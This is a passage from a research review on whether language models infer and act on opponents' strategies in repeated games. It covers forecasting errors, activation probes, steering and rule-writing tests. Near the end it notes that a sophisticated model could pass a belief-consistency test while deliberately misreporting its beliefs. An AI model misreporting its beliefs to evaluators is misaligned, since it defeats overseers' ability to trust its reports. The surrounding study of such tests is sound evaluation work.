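Forecast errors also need a reference point, such as the error from always answering 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, that constant guess has a squared error of 0.01, while a forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0225. The constant guess scores better, even though the forecast of 0.75 is on the correct side of 0.5. So a model can do worse than a constant guess and still have learned something about the opponent.

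### Opponents that reason about the model

Xie and colleagues are most interested in opponents that reason to different depths about the other player. When such an opponent is the seeker, at depth 0 it learns how often the hider uses each place and looks in the more likely one. At depth 1, it assumes that the hider is learning the seeker's habits in the same way. If it has mostly looked in place 1, it expects the hider to choose place 0, so it looks there. At depth 2, it assumes that the hider could be at depth 0 or depth 1 and estimates which from the play so far.

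At every move, the program estimates the probability that the model will make a particular move, then chooses its own move with a probability that depends on this estimate. The researchers know both probabilities. The program's full internal state has 2 numbers at depth 0, 13 at depth 1 and 37 at depth 2, so its current estimate isn't always enough to work out how it will update.

Three simpler opponents served as controls. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one learns which of its own actions have been rewarded, and one repeats its last move after a win and changes it after a loss (win-stay, lose-shift).

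### Winning without a model of the opponent

The win-stay, lose-shift player has an obvious rule, but a model can beat it without knowing the rule. Suppose the model is the seeker and has just looked in place 1. If the opponent was there, it lost and will move to place 0. If it was in place 0, it won and will stay there. Either way, the seeker should look in place 0 next. The same reasoning shows that a hider should also switch places every round. A player who simply alternates between 0 and 1 will therefore win every round after the first, in either role, as long as the opponent follows its rule exactly.

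In one set of live matches against this opponent, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 48 points in each of the 20 matches, with 49 wins and one loss. A player who alternates would get the same score after losing the first round. The score therefore doesn't show that the model was alternating or that it had worked out the opponent's rule.

Against the depth-2 opponent, the same model averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider. It won a little over a third of the rounds, far fewer than the half expected from random choices, so the opponent was evidently predicting its choices. The version with 3 billion weights lost less, averaging −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider.

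The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games, using the best reply to the opponent's next move as the right answer. Against the depth-2 opponent, its average score as seeker was −13.5 before this training and +2.3 after it. As hider, it went from −14.4 to −1.2. These gains are large, but both final scores are about what choosing moves by coin flip would earn. The model may have learned to predict this opponent slightly, or it may only have become harder to predict. Against GPT-5.4, it gained 1.9 points a match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider, so it was still predictable at least as hider.

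A version trained by reinforcement learning did best against win-stay, lose-shift, the opponent with the simplest weakness, averaging 38.3 points as seeker and 33.4 as hider. Against the depth-2 opponent, it averaged only 1.0 as seeker and 0.5 as hider. It lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles.

Xie and colleagues also had models write out an estimate of the opponent's strategy, a predicted move and the best response before acting. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning gained 9.0 points a match as hider against the depth-2 opponent, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 14.1. Its gain of 1.7 as seeker could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B did 27 to 32 points worse against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent when it wrote these out, perhaps because this disrupted a simple habit that had been working. Some of the open models' runs also differed in prompts and settings, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

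A model can forecast its opponent's move and then choose a response that doesn't fit the forecast. In a separate set of games, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had named as best. As seeker, however, it named the right response to its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, compared with 959 of 1,000 as hider. In both roles it mostly chose the place where it did not expect the opponent to be. This is right for a hider but wrong for a seeker, so better forecasts would have made the model a worse seeker.

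### Forecasts on recorded matches

In live play, two models soon face different histories, so Xie and colleagues also tested models on the same recorded matches. In these tests, the training that improved play had not produced good forecasts. On six recorded matches, one trained version that had also improved in live play reduced its squared error for the opponent's move from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 0.5 would have given 0.052.

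Another version learned to produce a chain of consistent answers. Its predicted move followed from its stated probability, its best response from the predicted move, and its action from the best response, each more than 99% of the time. But the probability forecasts at the start of the chain were less accurate than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078.

The researchers next trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the opponent's probabilities directly. The prompt described the opponent's type, settings and starting state, but not its current beliefs or the equations it used to update them. On 60 new ten-round matches, training reduced the error from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess.

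Removing the description undid most of this gain. On another 60 matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with the description (a typical miss of 11 percentage points) and 0.052 without it (23 points). The model had learned how opponents of a known type behave, but it was bad at working out the type from up to nine rounds of play.

Part of the increase may have come from the unfamiliar prompt, since the model had never trained without the description. To reduce this effect, the researchers trained two copies of the model further, one with the description in every example and the other with it in half of them. When tested without the description, the copy trained on mixed examples had an error of 0.034, which was 32% lower than the other copy's 0.049. This recovered about two fifths of the accuracy lost by removing the description. When tested with the description, the two copies did about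 equally well.

The mixed training improved forecasts for opponents of depth 1 and 2 but worsened them for depth 0. Even for depth 2, the improved model was not clearly better than a constant guess. All the opponents had the same settings, which the model could have learned in training, so it mainly had to infer which of three depths it faced. It would have to infer much more about an unfamiliar opponent. The experiment also can't distinguish better inference from getting used to prompts without a description.

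### GPT-5.4 with and without the opponent's beliefs

GPT-5.4 is much more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, though no longer among the strongest models. Xie and colleagues tested it on fixed histories at a medium reasoning setting, without training it on the task. They first ran a positive control to check that the model could do the necessary calculations. They gave it the opponent's exact rules and had it update the opponent's state each round from its own previous answer. It calculated the opponent's probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions. The other two were missing because one of the six matches stopped early.

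GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had only the history. Its forecasts had a squared error of 0.064 on 24 matches with 216 scored decisions. The error was 0.059 when it also had to report what the opponent believed about its next move, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The belief reports had an error of 0.027, which is worse than the 0.013 from always answering 0.5.

That constant is hard to beat because its error of 0.013 means the true beliefs were typically only about 11 points from 50%. GPT-5.4 could have got the direction of the beliefs right but exaggerated their strength. Even so, anyone who took its reports as probabilities would have been more accurate using the constant instead.

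The histories did contain useful information. A predictor that the researchers had trained on other matches between the same kinds of players had an error of 0.019 on the same observations. The comparison is useful but uneven, because the trained predictor had learned which opponents to expect, while GPT-5.4 had to consider anything an unknown player might do. That prior knowledge is a big advantage when there are at most nine earlier rounds to learn from.

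In the most informative test, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's belief report with the opponent's true belief. The test covered only 54 decisions from six matches.

| | Using its own belief reports | Using the opponent's true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the forecast | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Choices that matched the best action | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

The expected loss from choosing the wrong action fell by 0.19 points per decision, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.27. The researchers resampled whole matches to get this interval because decisions in the same match aren't independent, but six matches is a small sample. The second 96.3% comes from a different test than the one with known rules, and the two figures are equal by coincidence.

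GPT-5.4 made worse choices when given beliefs taken from other matches than when given its own reported beliefs, so it was using the content of the belief and not just benefiting from having a number in the prompt.

But using a true belief doesn't take much reasoning. A seeker that believes the model will hide in place 1 will probably look there. A model needs only this one step to choose correctly, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule of this kind could explain the result. The test shows that GPT-5.4 can act on information about the opponent that somebody else has worked out, but not that it could reconstruct several levels of reasoning from play.

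In another small test, GPT-5.4 chose the best response to its own forecast in all 54 decisions, under each of three answer formats. Unlike the small Qwen model, it could turn a forecast into an action, so the problem lay in how it made forecasts from the history.

### Asking for a prediction first

Older models sometimes had the opposite problem. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a coordination game in which two players choose between football and ballet. If both choose football, GPT-4 gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

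One partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing football, so their choices matched in five of the ten rounds and it earned 50 points. Matching the partner every round would have earned it 85. But when also asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 was right from round 5 onwards. When it made predictions as an outside observer of the same game, it was right from round 3.

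Getting round 3 right suggests a strong prior, because one choice of football and one of ballet fit many patterns besides alternation. GPT-4 probably expected the players to take turns because that is a common solution to this game. A partner with a less conventional pattern, such as football twice and then ballet once, would better test whether GPT-4 was learning from the moves.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it began alternating in round 5. They also tested this prompt with 195 people, who played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4 either with or without the prediction step. In the football and ballet game, the prediction step led to more successful coordination and higher scores for the people. The step seems to have helped GPT-4 act on what it could already predict. But a player who expects people to take turns will coordinate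 better with most of them without learning anything about the individual, so the average gain can't show how much GPT-4 learned about each person.

High scores in some other games are even weaker evidence of opponent modelling. In Akata and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 10 points instead of 8, and one who betrays a betraying partner gets 5 instead of 0. If the partner doesn't react to the player's moves, betrayal is the best choice whatever the player expects the partner to do. GPT-4 did well in this family of games mostly by betraying, which doesn't require predicting the partner's moves.

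Riemer and colleagues found a wider gap between prediction and play in a simpler game, 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it scored 0.97 points a round below the best possible. Random play would have scored 1 point below the best possible, while a simple learning program that started with no knowledge of the payoffs scored only 0.08 below it.

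The forecasts were probably accurate because a language model easily continues a list that repeats the same word. Acting on them was harder. Even when the researchers told the newer Llama-3 70B what the opponent was about to do, it fell short by 0.24 points a round, although instructions that put more emphasis on maximising the reward reduced the shortfall to 0.15.

A 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with extended reasoning, showed the reverse pattern. Against the same constant opponents, it fell short by only 0.07 points, slightly better than the learning program, but correctly predicted just 63.7% of their moves when asked. It played and predicted poorly against an opponent who reacted to earlier moves. Prediction and play came from separate prompts, so the model could do well at one and badly at the other.

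### When the forecasts are wrong but play improves

A more recent comparison with people shows that asking for a prediction can improve play even if the predictions are useless. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices affected the employee.

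The table shows average payoffs on the researchers' scale, where the 67 people averaged about 27. In the prediction step, the researchers asked the model to forecast the employer's choice before making its own.

| Model | Payoff without prediction step | Payoff with prediction step | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
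| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

Gemini and DeepSeek can't have gained by predicting the employer accurately. Their choices suggest a simpler explanation, that they became harder to predict. Without the prediction step, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and almost never changed its choice, so an employer that learns could easily catch it. With the step, it worked in 39.6% of rounds and changed its choice in about as many. Thinking about the employer seems to have made DeepSeek vary its behaviour, which helps against any opponent trying to predict it.

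Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. When the prompt included the prediction step, models that track the opponent fitted best, which the researchers interpret as more sophisticated reasoning. But that prompt required a prediction and then a choice based on it, so the instructions partly explain why the choices had that structure. GPT-5, which did not get the prediction step, reached 26.6, which was not significantly different from people.

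The same study offers stronger evidence that GPT-5 adapts to particular opponents. GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters for the moves, against programs with three different depths of reasoning, for 40 rounds each. It earned more than people at every depth. As the opponents became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better, while people did slightly worse. Against each opponent, its choices mostly matched those of a player reasoning one step deeper. One fixed strategy would not produce this pattern, because the right depth differed for each opponent.

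This evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred the depth of reasoning from GPT-5's choices and did not ask it for forecasts. They also left out the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model gave no clear result. GPT-5 players that matched the opponent's depth more often did not earn significantly more. The comparison with people was also uneven, because GPT-5 saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds for each choice and no record.

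GPT-5's good results are compatible with GPT-5.4's poor forecasts in hide-and-seek. The games and opponents differed, and GPT-5.4 never had more than nine earlier rounds from a match when making its forecasts. A player can also win without accurate probabilities, as happened with the forecast of 0.55.

### Systems that model the opponent before they act

Some developers build the chain into the software, so that the language model does only part of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated bargaining in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. They first had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash negotiate a sale 20 times, with the earlier negotiations in the prompt. In most pairings, the rewards in the last five rounds were about the same as in the first five.

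The system uses one language model to summarise the opponent's habits from earlier negotiations and then imitate the opponent. Another model proposes several strategies. The system simulates how the opponent would respond to each and chooses the most rewarding. Over repeated play, it earned higher rewards than several other methods.

The design follows fictitious play, a classical method in which a player counts the opponent's past moves and chooses the best response to their frequencies. With some added randomness, the method provably does about as well in the long run as the best single strategy chosen in hindsight, whatever the opponent does.

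But that guarantee doesn't require a working model. If a hider in the two-place game alternates perfectly, the counts are split evenly between the places. A seeker who relies on these counts will earn about zero. The guarantee still holds, because always looking in the same place would also earn about zero. A seeker who noticed the pattern would win every round.

Liu and colleagues also tell the imitating model to predict responses that favour the system's own side when it is uncertain how the opponent will respond. This optimism encourages the system to try strategies whose results are still unknown. It is sensible for earning rewards over many negotiations, but it makes some forecasts less accurate by design.

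*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to MicroRTS, a small war game in which players gather resources and build armies. The researchers describe every strategy by six features, such as how many workers gather resources and whether the player attacks or defends. An ordinary program summarises the opponent's moves, and a language model infers the opponent's six features from the summary. A separately trained neural network then picks the strategy most likely to beat the opponent's. The researchers report an 85.35% improvement over their baselines.

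Such a gain may come only partly from modelling this particular opponent. Simulating a negotiation helps to rule out bad offers even if the simulated opponent is a typical negotiator. Likewise, the neural network in MicroRTS has learned which strategies usually win, and may recommend a strong one even if the language model has misread the opponent. A tester could check this by giving the system the records of a different opponent and changing nothing else, an approach suggested by Xie and colleagues' test with beliefs from other matches. The part of the gain that disappeared would be due to knowing the opponent, and the rest to better general play.

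A player can also do well by changing the opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma-2 2B, a very small model, to play against each other. When both simply learned to maximise their own rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, they came to betray each other every time. The researchers then made one copy a "shaper", whose weights they updated only after it had played through several rounds of its opponent's training. This let it learn how its moves changed the opponent's later behaviour. The shaper steered the opponent into exploitable behaviour, and in cooperative games it steered both players towards better results.

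This happened through training, so it isn't in-context learning. The shaper never had to state a forecast, only to learn which of its own moves made the opponent more profitable to play against. A fixed-history test would miss this ability because the opponent's moves are already recorded. The payoff from live play would include it, but wouldn't separate the effects of prediction and influence.

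## Find out whether inference, report or action failed

A model that makes a bad move may have failed to work out the opponent's rule. It may instead have worked out the rule but stated something else when asked, or stated the rule correctly and then chosen a move that doesn't fit it. These failures need different remedies, and the payoff alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

In an invented game, the model earns these points:

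| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 2 | 8 |
| Model plays B | 6 | 3 |

The opponent plays B 70% of the time, so playing A earns 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 points on average, and playing B earns 3.9. The model plays B. To find out why, a tester can do the following:

1. Ask the model how likely the opponent is to play B.
2. Read the same quantity from the model's internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained for that purpose.
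3. Calculate the best response to each of these beliefs.
4. Compare both with the move the model made.

The tester should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because a request for a forecast can change how a model plays.

Suppose the model answers 30%. Playing B is the best response to that belief (5.1 points against 3.8), so the error came before the choice of move. If the probe also reads about 30%, the model probably failed to infer the opponent's habit. If the probe reads about 70%, the information was present but the answer didn't reflect it. If the model answers 70% and still plays B, it failed to choose the right action.

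A wrong belief can also come from uninformative examples. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, in the prisoner's dilemma against five simple programs. The prompt showed the last ten rounds, and the researchers measured the model's belief about its opponent and its intended move after each sentence of its reasoning. One program copied the model's previous move. In almost half of the rounds against this program, the model ended with the wrong belief, increasingly taking it for a player that always betrays. But after ten rounds of mutual betrayal, the record fits a copying player and one that always betrays equally well. The model would have had to cooperate once to tell them apart.

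A good move doesn't imply a correct belief either. Against a program that chose at random, the model identified the opponent only 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five types. It still gave the best move an average probability of 0.87, because constant betrayal is the best reply to any player who doesn't react.

### Stated and decoded beliefs in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, applied the whole procedure to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These are open models, which a probe requires, and none is close to the strongest of late 2026. They played three games:

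- Repeated two-action games like the one above, with random payoffs and an opponent who plays A with a fixed probability.
- An enlarged version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- The Chameleon, a word game for four in which everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then all vote on who the chameleon is.

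The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. For most quantities, they then fitted a probe of the form

belief = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers adjusted in training, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers knew the right answers because they controlled the games. They collected 4,000 two-action games and 2,000 poker hands, trained the probes on 65% of them, and used the rest to choose settings and test the probes.

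The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons: the opponent's action probabilities, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to switch), an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The stated beliefs were more accurate only for the secret word.

The secret word, the exception, was also the only quantity for which the researchers did not train a probe. They compared the activations with the model's own internal vectors for the candidate words, and they attribute the poor result to this method. Only the trained probes did better than the models' stated answers, and training may have given them an advantage. A probe trained on 1,300 poker hands can learn how these particular models bet with a high card, while the model has only the current hand to go on. *When Agents Say One Thing and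 Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty with probes, since the labels add outside information. The four results in which probes did better therefore don't establish that the models had inferred these quantities but failed to report them.

Even the decoded beliefs were less accurate when the opponents' behavior was more complex. In one test, the prompt described two possible opponents, for example one who plays A 28% of the time and one who plays it 63% of the time. Probes on the larger models identified the right opponent in more than 75% of games. Accuracy fell below 65% when each possible opponent had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds.

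Sobotka and colleagues also trained a probe to recover the opponent's past moves from Llama in round 15. The probe needed the least training to decode the first and latest moves, and the most to decode those in the middle. The researchers compare this to the human tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list. The result shows how accessible each move is, not how much it affects the model's belief, so it only suggests that beliefs give too much weight to the first and latest rounds.

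The evidence on updating is more direct. When the opponent makes a move, Bayes' rule requires the log odds of type 1 against type 2 to change by

log [ p(move | type 1) / p(move | type 2) ]

For the 28% and 63% players, a move of A should change the log odds by −0.81 and a move of B by +0.67. The researchers correlated changes in the decoded beliefs with these values. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial level. Llama's updates started at about the right size but became too small, so later evidence counted for less than it should have. The stated beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule, which makes it unlikely that the probe alone caused the pattern.

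### Did the probe do the inference?

The activations contain traces of the opponent's moves, so a probe might calculate the answer from those traces even if the model never did. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw history. Its inputs were the moves and payoffs of every earlier round, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, the candidate strategies or payoff tables. They ran this control only for Llama in the two-action games.

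The raw-history predictor estimated the opponent's action probabilities almost as well as the probe did, because counting how often the opponent played A is enough. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the equilibrium, while the probe did much better. The researchers conclude that the model itself had turned the history into estimates of both.

The result does show that some of the computation happened before the probe. But a linear predictor was bound to predict the opponent's type poorly. Suppose the opponent has played A in seven of ten rounds. That suggests type 2 if the prompt lists the 28% player as type 1 and the 63% player as type 2, and type 1 if the order is reversed. A weighted sum can't express how the meaning of the count depends on other numbers in the prompt.

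A language model's activations contain thousands of nonlinear combinations of its input. Some might help a probe find the type even if the model never worked it out. A better test would compare the probe with a nonlinear predictor trained on the raw history, or with a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The control also leaves out poker and The Chameleon, where a probe has the most to learn from labelled games.

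Two further analyses support the researchers' interpretation. The first measured how much the activations would shorten a message that gives the opponent's type, with a penalty for the number of examples a probe needs to become accurate. A compression ratio of 1 means the activations don't shorten the message. The ratio stayed near 1 in early layers but rose in later layers to 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen and 1.20 for gpt-oss. The second analysis showed that in Llama, the type became much easier to decode around layer 30, shortly before the model's coming move became more predictable in layers 35 to 40. We would expect this order if the model inferred the type and then used it, but the order doesn't prove that it did.

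Training a probe on random labels is a common control that can reveal a leak in the data, but it can't show that the ordinary probe merely reads out what the model has computed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used this control and found that the probe trained on random labels could not predict a model's final answer better than chance. No predictor trained on random labels could be expected to do so, however much calculation it could perform.

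### Acting on the decoded belief

Sobotka and colleagues next calculated what the models would have earned in the two-action games if they had chosen the best response to their decoded beliefs. The models would have earned more than they did in about 95% of games. Llama would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over its own play. This comparison holds whether or not the model uses the probe's direction internally.

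The 95% is less dramatic than it looks because it comes from comparing the best response with the model's full set of action probabilities. A language model nearly always gives the worse move some probability, so always choosing the better move beats it, even if only slightly. The figure mostly measures how often the decoded belief pointed to the better move.

The better move was easy to identify in these games. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in half of the games one move was better whatever the opponent did. By a rough calculation, a player who assumed that every opponent plays A half the time would choose the better move in about 86% of games, provided the opponents' habits were spread evenly, as they were in the probing experiment. That player would close about 87% of the gap between random and optimal play, while Llama closed 34.4%. Llama could have recovered most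 of its losses just by comparing its own payoffs, without any belief about the opponent.

Part of the trouble was that Llama preferred the letter "A". It often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when that response was called "A", but a much lower probability when it was called "B". Llama still preferred "A" when the researchers listed "B" first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt made the choices more balanced and changed the models' play considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

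To test whether the decoded beliefs affect the moves, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They used the probe's weights as the vector to push the model towards believing, for instance, that the opponent plays A more often. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it had when the opponent actually played that way. Steering succeeded in about 70% of trials in the two-action games, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In poker it did no better than chance for gpt-oss, and in The Chameleon, where the vector came from the untrained method, it stayed around chance.

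The 70% is evidence that the direction influences the choice. The weak effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the belief in that direction but use it poorly, or it may choose its move from another representation that the probe's vector only partly matches. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a gap between belief and action, because accurate information goes unused either way. That definition is reasonable, but someone trying to repair the model would still need to know which explanation is correct.

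### Newer models

The researchers repeated the tests that need only text with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The last two reasoned in writing before they answered. Their stated beliefs were more accurate in almost all cases and drifted from Bayes' rule more slowly, and they showed little preference for a letter.

GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, would have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games but 28.1% of three-action games. The three-action games are the better test, because only about one in nine has a move that is best whatever the opponent does. The 8.5% may not be comparable with the 95% for the open models, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to one move gains nothing in games where that move is already right. Sobotka and colleagues report this payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so their results don't show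 whether the reasoning models still fail to act on what they state.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides further evidence that the gap between report and action shrinks in stronger models. The researchers asked nine models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case. One set of cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision, such as a vote or a bet, for others. The researchers then tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers.

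It could for the most capable models, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where chance is 0.5. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' answers were much less consistent. These scores measure agreement among a model's answers, not accuracy, so a model that was sure that the wrong player was the werewolf and voted accordingly would still score well.

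A tester who asks for the forecast in a separate copy of the conversation should make that copy after the model has reasoned. Otherwise, the forecast may come from a different line of thought than the move. When two models in the study reasoned about the same case several times, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave.

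### Beliefs, values and actions in a grid world

A move also depends on the model's preferences, which the game experiments took from the payoff table. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to estimate a model's preferences. They had gpt-oss-20b walk through a 9 × 9 grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid and had no hidden opponent to infer, so this experiment concerns the later steps, from a belief to an action.

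The researchers used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They inferred the value it placed on each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

with both averages taken over the decoded belief. Across 3,194 decisions, the gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Meanwhile the decoded beliefs became vaguer. On states the probe had not seen in training, it named the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Reasoning apparently made the actions fit the beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise, though the information may also have moved to a form that this probe reads less well.

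The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices among four actions before reasoning and 45.2% after. A large gap may therefore mean that the model acted against its values or that the researchers estimated those values badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reward functions and planners applies here, because the researchers used the same choices to infer the model's values and to judge how well it acted on them.

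A few failures can be identified without estimating values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. But the separate question may have led it to infer something it had not inferred when it moved.

Okcu and colleagues also changed the reasoning text and the activations to see which affected the action. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice made it switch in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it had favoured the first. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Adding a vector associated with a particular action to the activations produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random vector did. They made these activation edits where a probe could predict well how decided the model was. So being able to decode information easily from activations does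 not guarantee that editing them there will change behaviour, although other edits might have worked better.

### When only behaviour is observable

Testers outside the company that runs a commercial model usually can't read its activations, so their evidence is limited to the model's forecasts, written reasoning and actions.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used written reasoning for an early measure of the "knowing-doing gap", checking whether a model chose the option that it had calculated to have the highest value. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) extends the idea to a 26-week simulation of stock ordering, in which conditions such as port congestion or a failing supplier are hidden and the model has to explain each order. A score of 0 means that the model did as well as a simple rule that ignores all signs of trouble, and 1 means that it did as well as a Bayesian program with the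 same observations.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of them did worse than the simple rule. Detection therefore can't explain the differences between them. Some of the shortfall may still be a failure of inference, because a good order also requires forecasting how long a problem will last, and the models got only a description in words while the Bayesian program knew the exact probabilities.

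If a model's forecast is right but its move is not the best response, the tester can attribute the failure to action, as long as the model's goal is clear. If the forecast is wrong, the tester can give the model the true belief, as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. If the model then chooses better, it can use the information, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model had failed to infer it or only to report it.

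Yamin and colleagues offer a way to detect some failures of report. Suppose a model states a 60% chance of A in many rounds, but sometimes acts as if it expected A and sometimes as if it expected B. If the opponent plays A more often in the rounds where the model prepared for it, the model's choices contain information missing from its forecasts. Formally, among cases with the same stated belief, the action should give an observer no further information about the truth.

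GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout were tested on medical diagnosis, and all three violated the condition on all four tasks. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama, and by about 5% or 6% for the others. A tester could apply the same method to opponents, given many rounds and a record of what the opponents did.

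Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that never inferred the opponent's rule would pass if its forecasts and moves were equally uninformed. Yamin and colleagues add that a sophisticated enough model could also pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

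## Have it write the rule down and check it

A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by asking the model for the rule itself, in words or as a program. Anyone can then read the rule, run it on new cases and compare it with rival rules. The result doesn't depend on whether the model was reporting its beliefs sincerely. A rule also covers cases nobody has asked about yet, so it is harder to get right by luck than a single forecast.

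A good written rule doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Wang and colleagues found with rock-paper-scissors players that a model can name a strategy without following it.

### Propose, score, query, revise

Suppose a language model reads the refund agent's log and writes three candidate rules. Under rule A, the agent refunds damaged items, and under rule B, it refunds orders under 50 dollars. Rule C is the same as rule B, except that the agent doesn't give the refund if the customer has already made two claims that month.

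An ordinary program can run all three rules on the log and count how many decisions each gets right. If they do equally well, more thought about the same log won't help, and the tester needs new requests on which the rules disagree.

| New request | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged 20-dollar mug, first claim | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Intact 30-dollar kettle, first claim | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
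| Intact 30-dollar kettle, third claim | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The mug doesn't help test the rules, but the two kettles are enough to identify the right one of the three if the agent makes no random errors. If the agent refuses the kettle on a first claim and approves it on a third, all three rules are wrong and the model has to write new ones.

The last step is to test the surviving rule on cases that were not used to write or choose it. Otherwise, the rule could be a program that only lists each request in the log with the agent's decision. That program would get the whole log right but be useless for any other request.

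Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built most of this procedure into software that learns the rules of simple video games, rather than a model of an agent. The software keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each runnable as a game. It replays its own moves under every candidate, gives more weight to those that reproduce what happened, and then revises the candidates one rule at a time. When it chooses what to try next, it gives extra value to collisions between objects for which the candidates predict different outcomes. A game with only five objects allows more than 10²⁰ sets of rules, so the software can't check them all. A language model helps by turning written advice from earlier players into likely rules.

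Queries on which the candidate rules disagree are useful because they remove candidates quickly. With eight equally probable rules and no random errors, a query that splits them four against four always leaves four, while one on which seven agree leaves an average of 6.25.

Choosing queries requires access to the target, such as a test copy of the refund agent. Someone with only the log is limited to the cases it contains.

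### Hidden programs, languages and equations

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared these two situations, mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They hid three kinds of system:

- 100 short programs that turn one list of numbers into another, for example by returning only the third number.
- 46 formal languages, which are rules about which strings of letters are allowed, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs.
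- Equations that score a basket of goods, where the model learns only which of two baskets scores higher.

The equations have the form

U = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + …)^(1/r)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the quantities of each good, the a's are their weights, and r determines how easily one good can replace another. The hidden systems make no random errors.

In the passive condition, GPT-4o got between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples and then wrote down the rule. Another version of GPT-4o scored the rules for programs and languages out of 10. For the equations, the researchers compared GPT-4o's numbers with the true ones. The reference learners were Bayesian programs from earlier research, one for each kind of system.

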